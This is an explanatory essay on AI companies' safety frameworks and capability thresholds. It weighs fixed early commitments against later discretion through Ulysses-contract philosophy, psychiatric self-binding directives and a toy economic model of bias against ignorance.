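# The costs of fixing AI safety thresholds before the risks are understood

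## What AI safety thresholds are and what the dispute is about

An AI safety threshold is a level of ability that a company names in advance, together with what it will do when one of its AI models reaches that level. Most thresholds concern help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, or the automation of AI research. Companies set them out in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do about the results. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

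The companies wrote these documents before any model had the abilities in question, and people disagree about whether that was wise. A threshold set early may be in the wrong place, but a company that waits will have to set it when it has a finished product and close competitors. Governments face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

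### From a test result to a consequence

Most thresholds are part of an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place or will not proceed". In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer on these commitments that included an example about chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer of those people want to. The worry in the example is that a model able to guide a novice through the work would give expert help to anyone with access to it.

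The "if" half has to define the novice and success. The Carnegie Endowment describes a novice with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model reaches the threshold when its advice would give that person a substantial chance (more than 10 percent, for instance) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Companies use looser wording, as shown by the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021, so help that a rival's chatbot already gives still counts.

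Testers then have to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. They can't run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to recruit novices, give some of them the model, and see how many manage to make and release a weapon. Instead, they can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They can also have novices chat with a human expert who plays the part of a future model, which shows where in the process advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024, such as sets of chemistry and biology questions, were much cheaper and deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably well short of the threshold, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance, but a high score could mean either that the model is over the threshold or that it is only good at exam questions.

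So the tests are better at showing that a model's risk is low than that it is high, and as models improve, developers reach a point where they can show neither. One remedy is a buffer, which means applying safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, without waiting for proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novice weapon-makers. Similarly, OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack ability in Astra, an upcoming model. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model did meet that threshold.

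The "then" half is a set of safeguards, which Anthropic groups into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) tied to capability thresholds. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company modeled the levels on laboratory biosafety levels, starting at ASL-1 for systems as limited as a chess-playing program. The CBRN-3 threshold requires ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025.

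ASL-3 has two parts. One keeps users from extracting dangerous help. In a plan of October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company described four layers for this purpose:

- controls on who gets which kind of access;
- classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers as they pass);
- slower monitoring after the fact;
- a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules.

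The other part protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The plan included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and using decoy weights to expose intruders.

A company has to keep updating its safeguards against jailbreaks after it builds them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company marked as complete a goal of finding jailbreaks with its own automated system at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined.

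The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model whose abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds. It also allowed this for a model that had passed a threshold, provided that the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and Anthropic had confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stronger. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Anthropic's policy in 2024 included a commitment to pause deployment and development as needed if safeguards were not ready in time. Pausing gives an if-then commitment its force, and it also costs a company more than any other step.

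### Who has a framework, and what binds them

METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Sixteen companies had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more did so later. Nine of the twelve published frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain both kinds of halting condition.

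Most of this is voluntary, though less so than it was. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds and to comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May of that year to explain how its practices fit both. Neither text sets the thresholds, so developers still choose their own.

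### What "rigid" can mean

Critics and supporters of rigid thresholds often have different properties in mind. They mix up at least four: how exact the trigger is, how severe the consequence is, how hard the rule is to revise, and how early it was written.

The most exact trigger available is the amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure, and outsiders can verify it. But it is a poor guide to danger, and the 166 specialists surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) widely agreed that nobody should use it alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds instead, saying they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. Even a threshold with a number in it can be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, as worded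 in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

The clarification left open what evidence counts. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published its view that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

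A threshold's severity depends on what must happen once a model reaches it. The mildest thresholds create only a duty to notify someone. The most severe, which specialists call red lines, mark abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels between these extremes. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's first framework named capability levels but did not tie them to particular safeguards, which the company would decide case by case.

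Nearly all the frameworks are easy to revise. OpenAI (2023) called its first version "a living document". Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and it logs the changes publicly. A company can also include an escape clause, a condition under which it may set the commitment aside, usually with a duty to say so publicly. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a developer that may stop complying if a rival not bound by the commitments is close to building more capable models. How hard a rule is to change matters most to those who see a threshold as a Ulysses contract, a decision to restrict one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly then.

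A threshold can be years old by the time a model reaches it. Nearly three years passed between OpenAI's first framework and the first model it placed at "Critical". In August 2026, as its models approached or crossed these thresholds, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

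A rule can be strict on one of these counts and loose on another. Anthropic's 2023 policy was early and, in places, very exact. It set a three-month interval between rounds of testing, and the company later reported that it had finished one round three days late. The policy was also easy to change, and in October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. CBRN-3 has an inexact trigger ("significantly help") and a demanding consequence, while a computation threshold that only obliges a developer to notify a regulator has an exact trigger and a light consequence. The term "rigid threshold" is most useful for a threshold that has a definite trigger, a definite consequence and a text that is hard to revise, whether it is adopted early or late.

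### The two arguments

The alternative to a threshold is discretion, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge when the case arises. That person may still choose to wait. Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The dispute is about how much to leave to such decisions and how much to settle beforehand.

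The case against settling much beforehand could be called the misplacement argument:

1. Companies often misplace the thresholds that they write before they understand the risk.
2. A company with a misplaced threshold either keeps it, at needless cost, or openly drops it.
3. Openly dropping a threshold discredits the company's later commitments.
4. Therefore early thresholds should be few, or easy to revise.

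A misplaced threshold can trigger before the risk is real, which is a false alarm, or after it, which is a missed danger. "Needless cost" in premise 2 fits the false alarm best, because the company pays for safeguards or delays a product to no purpose. With a missed danger, keeping the threshold leaves people relying on a line that gives no warning. Supporters of thresholds concede a good part of premise 1. The Carnegie Endowment, which favours if-then commitments, warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two". Anthropic drew a similar lesson from the first year of its own policy and wrote that it needed "more flexibility". Premise 3 is that regulators, rivals and the public will trust a company's later promises less, including promises about thresholds that are in the right place.

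Premise 2 leaves out the company that keeps the words of a threshold and quietly reads them differently. That company is the main concern of people on the other side, whose case could be called the self-interest argument:

1. Whoever decides later will be an interested party under pressure.
2. That party will read loose terms in its own favour.
3. Therefore an imperfect early line beats later judgment.

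The pressure in premise 1 is mostly commercial. By the time a model nears a threshold, its developer has already paid to train it. Amodei has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a delay of weeks is substantial. Premise 2 rests on motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence to support the conclusion one already wants, so it does not require bad faith. Specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

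Critics have pointed to loose terms of this kind in the frameworks themselves. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, a commentator complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards sections did not state how much assurance the company would require, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi discussed a critic's related charge that Anthropic's 2026 revision abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

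The premises of the two arguments are compatible, because a company can easily be ignorant when it sets a threshold and biased when the threshold is reached. One argument rests on what the company knows when it sets a threshold and how people react if it drops one. The other rests on what the company wants when a threshold is reached. Each conclusion also depends on whether misplaced thresholds do more harm than self-serving judgment, which neither set of premises establishes.

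The dispute is sharpest over revising thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Someone persuaded by the misplacement argument can see this as a sensible way to correct an outdated rule, while someone persuaded by the self-interest argument sees a way out of the company's commitments that OpenAI itself decides when to use.

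## Ulysses contracts and the objections to them

Supporters of firm thresholds compare a company that binds itself in advance with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast. How strong the comparison is depends on how closely the two situations match.

In A. T. Murray's translation of Homer's *Odyssey* (1919), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew must tie him to the mast and add more rope if he begs them to let him go. Ulysses explains this to the crew before they arrive. When the Sirens promise him knowledge, he signals to the men to untie him, but two of them tighten the ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and release him.

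Ulysses knew what the danger was, where it was and when it would be over, but he feared his own reaction to it. The men who held the rope couldn't hear the Sirens' song, knew the plan, and would have been in danger themselves if they had let him go. He could more simply have put wax in his own ears. He needed the rope only because he wanted to hear the song and survive.

### The theory of self-binding

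Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, turned the story into a theory in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He argued that people who know they are weak-willed can achieve indirectly what a fully rational person would achieve directly, by binding themselves in advance. For an act to count as binding, the person must do it in order to make a certain later choice more likely, so a smoker who leaves his cigarettes at home by accident has not bound himself. The act must change something in the outside world, because a resolution relies on the will that the person expects to fail. It must also take options away from the later self and be easier than the later choice would have been without it.

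People rarely bind themselves physically, as Ulysses did. Elster thought that making an act physically impossible usually had too many drawbacks, and that attaching a penalty to it was often better. A smoker does this when he tells his friends that he is quitting. He can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic comments if he does. Published AI thresholds mostly work the same way. A company can still release a model that has crossed one, but it has to put up with people pointing to its promise.

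The economist Thomas Schelling was interested in how such a person differs from someone whose tastes merely change. In the lectures published as *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982), he gave the example of a hotel guest who knows that he will want to watch a late film. Normally the guest would make sure that his room had a television, but if he has a problem of self-command, he asks for a room without one to stop himself from watching the film later.

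Schelling's main example was Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Ahab has lost a leg, and the ship's blacksmith is coming to cauterize the stump with a hot iron. Ahab knows what is about to happen and clearly asks for it to stop, but three sailors hold him down. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since Ahab would surely thank them afterward. He came to doubt that the thanks prove anything, because they come from a man whose pain is over, and the advice to go ahead comes from people who are not about to feel any. He concluded that he was choosing to side with the Ahab who wants to live, and that he had no way to weigh an hour of agony against a life.

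### Consent in advance to psychiatric treatment

The most detailed proposals for real Ulysses contracts come from psychiatry. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions, mostly for mania. During one episode people stripped his flat of everything, including the bed. When he is manic he feels well and thinks everyone else has the diagnosis wrong. When he is well he asks his doctors to hospitalize him by force as soon as the next episode starts, even if he still seems to be in control. The signs he lists are fast speech, irritability, grand ideas, "bible-bashing" and going traveling. English law gives the doctors no established way to act on this request, so they usually wait until he is much worse.

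The document P wants is a self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to treatment that he expects to refuse. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, these differ from ordinary advance directives partly because the patient cannot revoke them in the circumstances they were written for. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, but Gergel and Owen found the safeguards so complicated that hardly anyone used them. Rights are another obstacle. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser analyzed such contracts in "Ulysses and the Psychiatrists" (1982), and Schelling concluded from her article that an arrangement could be best for these patients and still conflict with constitutional principles of much wider scope.

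Many patients like the idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed the written answers of 565 people with bipolar disorder. Of these, 82 percent were in favor, and 89 percent of the supporters said one reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Another 12 percent were against, and 40 percent of the opponents said that their thinking when unwell was valid. The figures are a poor guide to patients in general, because only about 6 percent of the charity members who received the survey completed it and the question opened with the remark that some people think such statements are a good idea.

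### When the later refusal rests on new information

Someone who refuses to abide by a Ulysses contract may have learned something new, but the contract treats the refusal as a symptom. Schelling imagined a smoker who has arranged to pay a penalty whenever someone catches him smoking. The smoker might then learn that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, that somebody has developed a harmless tobacco, or that he is not susceptible to the hazards. He would want the contract to release him in these cases, because the facts have changed and his aims have not, but to hold him if he simply craves a cigarette.

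Temptation often feels like learning. The Sirens offered Ulysses knowledge, and P, when manic, is sure that he sees things correctly. But sometimes the ordeal does teach something. Schelling asked whether a patient who agreed to a painful operation should be able to call it off once he discovers how much it hurts, which he could not have known when he agreed.

The usual reply is to let someone else decide whether the contract ends early. Schelling suggested that if a person has signed himself into a cell to quit smoking and screams to get out, somebody should check what he is screaming about. If he only wants cigarettes, the contract stands. Gergel and Owen propose something similar for P. His warning signs would trigger an assessment of whether he can still decide about treatment, and doctors could overrule him only if he cannot. In one study they cite, 97 percent of patients admitted with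 mania had impaired capacity, so the assessment would rarely free someone in P's position by mistake once he was ill enough for hospital.

The reply has a drawback, however, because P wants help before he reaches that point, when he might still be judged competent. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, the contracts proposed in health care are usually meant for a time when the patient is most likely legally competent. A contract that releases everyone who is competent is easier to defend but protects P less.

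### Which self has authority

Even if the facts stay the same, it isn't obvious that the earlier self's decision should bind the later one. Schelling pointed out that he was always awake when he wrote about people who refuse to get out of bed, so the self that prefers bed had no say. The wrong self can also act first. Mr. Hyde might sign a contract requiring Dr. Jekyll to keep the potion in the house.

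Philosophers have argued about this most over dementia. Ronald Dworkin held in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person had while competent should govern what happens to her after she loses competence, a principle called precedent autonomy. He applied it even to a patient who seems content in her dementia but had earlier asked not to receive life-saving treatment. Dresser objected that people write such instructions with little idea of what life with dementia will be like, and that doctors should not neglect the interests of the patient in front of them.

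Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) involves no illness. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. Because he expects his ideals to fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, telling her that the man who asks will no longer be him. Decades later, her middle-aged husband asks her to revoke the document. He is sane and well-informed and knows everything the young man knew, but he values different things.

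In the medical cases, decision-making capacity lets us choose between the selves without judging whose values are better, but it doesn't help with the nobleman. A better reply in his case is that the outcome affects other people. The peasants can want the earlier decision to stand without having an opinion about which man is the real one. Schelling made the same point about a man who is violent when drunk, whose family and friends have their own reasons to keep him sober, whichever self is his true one.

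This second reply fits the case of AI developers well, since their thresholds mostly concern harm to people outside the company. But it changes the argument. If outsiders may hold a company to a limit because of the risk to them, they would have that reason even without a promise. The promise then serves as evidence of what the company itself thought reasonable before it had a finished model to sell.

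### Who holds the rope

A promise needs a recipient, who can always release you from it. Schelling concluded that you cannot make a legally binding promise to yourself, since you could release yourself whenever you liked. He added that a contract needs somebody with an interest in enforcing it. A lender will pursue him for repayment, but nobody will check whether he kept a vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. Someone who wants discipline can join the army, because the army has its own reasons to keep him.

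The enforcer also needs to know when to refuse. In *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc opens by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a related difficulty about a drinker who gives a friend his car keys. If the drinker's child falls ill during the party and nobody else can drive, the friend has to reconsider whether to keep the keys. The drinker has therefore handed the judgment to his friend rather than replaced it with a mechanism.

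That is often all he needs, because the friend is sober. Ulysses's crew could hold him to his instructions without being wiser than he was, because they had wax in their ears and had heard those instructions while he was in his right mind. The bound person must also be unable to replace the enforcer. In the short forum post *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, Ulysses orders the ship to turn back after his release, and when his crew refuse, he finds ignorant sailors who will do it.

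AI developers are weak on this count because a company that writes, interprets and amends its own framework controls its own restraints. Its safety staff may resist, but they work for the executives they would have to restrain, and those who own shares also gain from a release. California's law helps somewhat by giving the state a reason to check compliance, but the company still chooses the commitments it must meet.

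Schelling also worried about enforcers who are too strong. The objection that appealed to him most was that once people can bind themselves, others will press them to do it. He cited a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. This objection is much weaker when applied to companies, because governments often press them to accept limits and they have no body or private life to protect.

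### Whether a group can bind itself

In 1979 Elster suggested that societies could bind themselves as Ulysses did, for example with constitutions. He took most of this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), a book that shares its title with Pelc's essay. Constitution writers mainly bind others, including their political opponents and generations not yet born. An individual may have a part that plans for the long term, but society, Elster wrote, "has neither an ego nor an id", and no group within it has a special claim to speak for the general interest. He also doubted that constitutions bind at all, because nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments. Making a constitution easier to amend lets people correct mistakes, but it also protects them less from what they might do in their worst moments.

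In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. Part of his answer is that constitutional rules, like rules of grammar, make it possible to take part. That defense works for rules about how to vote or who may speak, but it doesn't obviously work for rules that forbid a particular act, as most AI thresholds do.

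A company falls somewhere between a person and a society. It can sign a contract that still holds after every signatory has left, and it answers to outside courts and regulators, so Elster's doubt about whether anyone outside can enforce the commitment applies less. His point about binding others applies more, since the people who draft a safety framework are often not the ones who later have to delay a product to comply with it. To an outsider, the company may seem to be restraining itself, while an insider sees that one department won an argument in 2023 and another wants to reopen it. The company can ask new executives to accept the framework when they take the job, which comes closer to real consent, but they can still propose amendments afterward.

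### How well the comparison fits an AI developer

Ulysses had much better information than a developer writing a threshold. Circe had told him what the Sirens did, and the bones there confirmed it. The companies that wrote the first frameworks could name the kind of danger but had to guess which test score would show that it had arrived. Ulysses also knew the pressure would end once he had sailed past the Sirens, whereas a company that has dealt with one model is already training the next and still faces its rivals.

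P's position is perhaps the closer comparison. He can write a useful list of warning signs because he has been through so many episodes, and he could hardly have written it after the first one. Developers in 2023 were like P after his first episode. They have since seen models approach or cross several thresholds, so a threshold written now should be better placed than one written in 2023, although they will again have little experience to draw on when new kinds of ability appear.

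Ulysses's knowledge of himself carries over much better to AI developers. A developer can predict that it will be under commercial pressure when its model nears a threshold, even if it doesn't know whether the danger will come from biology or from cyberattacks. But the song would certainly have overpowered Ulysses, whereas commercial pressure biases people who can still reason. Some of what the developer's later self says will therefore be right, so ignoring all of it does more harm than it would have in Ulysses's case.

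These two kinds of knowledge justify different constraints. A company that knows where the danger lies can fix its course in advance, but one that knows only that its judgment will be biased has better grounds for fixing who will decide, what evidence they must have and how long they must wait. Schelling mentioned legal devices of this kind, such as requiring two readings of a bill. Circe prescribed ropes for the Sirens, but at the next danger, where Ulysses had to choose between two deadly routes and no song would cloud his mind, she described both and told him to think it over himself. Her one firm instruction there was to row past the monster Scylla without stopping to arm, but nobody was there to enforce it, and he forgot it and put on his armor.

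### Two invented cases

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, publish the same threshold in 2024. If a model beats the average expert on a set of questions about handling viruses, the company will not release it until stronger safeguards are ready. In 2026 each has a model that exceeds the threshold, the safeguards are two months away, and a rival is about to launch. Each announces that the questions turned out to be a poor measure of danger, revises its threshold and releases the model.

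Alder already had doubts about its threshold six months before its new model finished training. It gave novices an older model that scored just below the threshold and had them try laboratory tasks with a harmless virus. They did no better than novices who used a search engine. Alder published the result and proposed replacing the test questions with the laboratory tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the new model is more capable than the one in the study.

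Nobody at Birch questioned the test until the score came in. The team then checked only the questions the model had answered correctly and found flaws in some of them. Without the flawed questions, the score falls just below the threshold. The flaws are real, and the team sincerely believes the correction was overdue.

Alder changed its mind because of information and Birch because of a motive, yet their announcements could be nearly identical, since both companies benefit from the change and cite true facts. Asking whether they are sincere won't show which company had which reason.

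Dates are more useful, because Alder's doubts were on record before it knew which side of the threshold its model would fall on. An observer can also ask what the people who wrote the threshold in 2024 would have said if told the new fact but not about the launch. Schelling's smoker would have accepted harmless tobacco as a reason to smoke. The people who wrote the threshold cared about whether novices could do the work, so they would have taken Alder's study seriously, though they might have asked for a repeat with the new model. If told about the flawed questions, they would have asked Birch to check the whole set and score the model again. An outside expert can do that, and might find that Birch's model belongs below the threshold.

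It also matters what replaces the old threshold. Alder has committed itself to a test that its next model could fail, while Birch has kept the old threshold and moved its model to the other side of it. Waiting periods work against impulses that fade, but competitive pressure does not fade in two months, so a company that still wants to release after waiting has proved little about its motives. The wait is useful mainly because it gives other people time to look at the evidence.

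A company that knows what observers look for could commission skeptical studies of all its tests early, keep the results on file and cite only the ones that help when a model crosses a threshold. The studies' dates would look as good as Alder's. To catch this, an observer would need, before the model's score was known, a list of every study the company had started, including those that suggested its thresholds were too lax.

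## When a fixed rule beats later judgment: a simple model

Economists have studied the choice between setting a rule early, when little is known, and deciding later, when judgment may be biased, in retirement saving, public budgets and monetary policy. A toy model with two quantities is enough to understand most of what they found. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either quantity for an AI developer.

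### Ignorance against bias

Imagine a scale of AI capability with one correct threshold. AI models below it are harmless, and models above it need stronger safeguards. At first nobody knows where the correct threshold is. The company's best guess is typically off by *s* points in either direction, where *s* is the standard deviation of the error.

The company can write its best guess of the right threshold into a fixed rule now, or let its executives set the threshold later. By then the executives will know the right level exactly, but they will set the threshold *b* points above it because a higher threshold lets them release more products.

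Suppose the harm grows with the square of the error, so that a threshold that is off by two points does four times as much harm as one that is off by one. The average harm from the fixed rule is then *s*², and the harm from discretion is *b*². The fixed rule is better whenever *s* is smaller than *b*.

With *s* = 3 and *b* = 2, the rule gives a loss of 9 and discretion a loss of 4, so the company should wait. If research then reduces *s* to 1, the loss from the rule falls to 1 and the loss from discretion stays at 4. The rule is now better because the company knows more, even though the executives are as biased as before.

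This comparison favors discretion in one respect, because it assumes that the executives will eventually know the answer. In the grey zone, where tests can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, they may still be guessing when they decide. If their estimate is typically off by 2 points, discretion produces a loss of 4 from the bias and another 4 from the guesswork. The total of 8 is only slightly below the rule's 9.

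### When to write the rule

A company can also write its rule at some point in between. Waiting lowers *s* as people come to understand the risk, but it may well raise *b*, because the company will have more money at stake and closer competitors. Executives who write a rule under pressure will build some of their bias into it, so the rule's loss is *s*² + *b*², using the values for the year they write it.

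| Year | *s* | *b* | Cost of a rule written that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

By year 4 the executives know the answer, so writing a rule then is the same as using discretion. The public would do best with a rule written in year 3.

The executives of year 3 sincerely believe that the threshold belongs 1.5 points higher than it really does. By their own estimate, a rule written now would typically be off by one point, for a cost of 1. If they leave the decision to year 4, their successors will set the threshold only half a point above where they themselves would want it, for a cost of 0.25. So they prefer to wait, even though year 3 is when the public most needs them to write the rule. In years 1 and 2 they would also prefer to wait, and the public would agree.

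A regulator that knew as much as the company, and whose bias did not grow with the company's revenue, could write the year 3 rule at a cost of 1. But a regulator would probably know less, because the company that builds a new AI model holds most of the evidence about it.

The pattern depends on *b* rising, which is plausible but not certain, since a company might become more careful as more people watch it. The model also can't explain why several companies published thresholds in 2023, when they knew least about the risks. Presumably they gained something from the promise that the model leaves out, such as goodwill with governments.

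### A ceiling with freedom below it

The company can choose an arrangement between a fixed number and complete freedom. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) looks for the best one, using the example of a person who wants to save but will later learn how badly she needs to spend, and will then be tempted to spend too much. She faces a trade-off between commitment and flexibility only because nobody else can verify her need. If she could prove it to an outsider, a contract could tie her spending to that need and prevent her from overspending.

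Their main result is that the best arrangement includes a minimum level of savings, with some freedom above it. Under a wide class of assumptions about how needs vary, no other restriction is worth having. When the temptation is mild, this is true under practically all such assumptions.

Suppose that a person's need to spend can be anywhere up to 1.5, and that when the time comes she will give the future only 80 percent of the weight she now thinks it deserves. If her need is 1.3, she will ask to spend as much as an untempted person whose need is 1.3 divided by 0.8, or about 1.6. Since nobody's need can be that high, her earlier self can refuse the request without knowing her circumstances and lose nothing. Requests that an untempted person could also have made are harder to judge, because they might be justified.

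For an AI threshold, the equivalent of minimum savings is a ceiling, and the executives may set the threshold anywhere up to it. Assume that the right threshold follows a bell curve around the company's best guess. With *s* = 3 and *b* = 2, the best ceiling is about 3.2 points above the guess. It keeps the executives from setting the threshold as high as they want about one time in three, and it lowers the cost modestly, from 4 to 3.5. With *s* = 1, the best ceiling falls almost to the guess itself, so it hardly differs from a fixed rule. Amador and colleagues found the same tendency in a case with only two levels of need, where a saver should have less freedom the more her two selves disagree relative to how much her needs vary.

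The disagreement can be between two parties instead of within one person. The same mathematics applies to citizens whose government overvalues public spending, and to parents whose child undervalues school. A public worried about an AI developer is in much the same position as those citizens.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Squared error gives the same penalty to a threshold that is two points too low as to one that is two points too high. This is hard to defend for dangerous capabilities, because missing a danger could kill people, while a false alarm costs money.

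So let each point by which the threshold triggers too early cost *f*, and each point by which it triggers too late cost *m*. Now consider raising the threshold slightly. If the danger lies above it, the change saves *f* per point, because the false alarm gets shorter. If the danger lies below it, the change adds *m* per point. Call the probability that the danger comes sooner than the threshold *p*. Raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as *f*(1 − *p*) is larger than *mp*, and the best place is where the two are equal:

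*p* = *f* / (*f* + *m*)

Operations researchers use the same formula to work out how many papers a newsvendor should buy in the morning, when he loses a little on each unsold copy and more on each customer he turns away.

If the loss per point is nine times as large for a missed danger as for a false alarm, *p* is one tenth. The threshold then belongs at the 10th percentile of the places where the danger might begin, and it will trigger too early nine times in ten. With *s* = 3, it sits 3.8 points below the company's best guess, and when it triggers too early, it does so by an average of 4.4 points. Even so, if *f* is 1, its average loss is 5.3, compared with 12 for a threshold at the best guess.

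A false alarm is therefore very weak evidence that someone put a threshold in the wrong place. The well-placed threshold triggers early 90% of the time, and one set far too low, at the 1st percentile, triggers early 99% of the time, so a single early trigger barely helps an observer distinguish them. A missed danger is more informative, because it happens 10% of the time with the well-placed threshold and 50% of the time with a threshold at the best guess.

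A list of thresholds that triggered before the risk was real therefore does not establish the first premise of the misplacement argument, that companies often misplace their early thresholds. A critic would have to show how early the thresholds triggered and what was lost as a result, or show that the people who wrote them were trying to set them at their best guess of where the risk would become real, and missed.

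A supporter of strict thresholds can also use the formula to defend any false alarm by assuming a large enough *m*, and nobody has a good estimate of *m* or *f*. If a missed danger is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold belongs at the 25th percentile, and if the two are equally bad, it belongs at the 50th. Two people who agree about the science can therefore put the threshold several points apart.

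Unequal costs also strengthen the case for a fixed rule over discretion. Executives who know the right threshold but set theirs 2 points above it always act late, at a cost of 9 per point, or 18. The fixed rule costs only 5.3 even when *s* is 3, the case where squared errors favored waiting. This reversal comes from the unequal costs rather than from dropping the squares, because with *f* and *m* both equal to 1, the rule costs 2.4 and discretion 2, so waiting is still slightly better. Commercial bias nearly always pushes the threshold too high, which is the more costly error, whereas a company unsure of the right threshold can set a fixed one low so that most of its errors are the less costly kind. At nine to one, discretion wins only if *s* is more than about five times *b*.

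This is probably the best formal support for the self-interest argument. But it assumes that the bias stays at 2 points however bad a missed danger would be. Executives might bend their judgment less if they expected deaths than if they expected a fine.

### Escape clauses and their price

Many commitments include an escape clause, and METR suggested one for AI developers in 2023. The toy model treats such a clause as a penalty for raising the threshold. Suppose again that errors are squared, with *s* = 3 and *b* = 2, and that the threshold is set at the company's best guess. The executives can always choose a lower threshold, but to choose a higher one they must accept a penalty of 16, which equals their loss from being stuck 4 points below the threshold they want.

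The executives want to be 2 points above the right place, so they pay only when the right place is more than 2 points above the rule. That is exactly when the rule is further from the right place than their own biased choice would be. The error never exceeds 2 points, and the average cost falls to 2.6, lower than under any arrangement considered so far. If the price is 4 instead of 16, the executives pay half the time, often when the rule is closer to the right place than their choice, and the average cost rises to 3.3.

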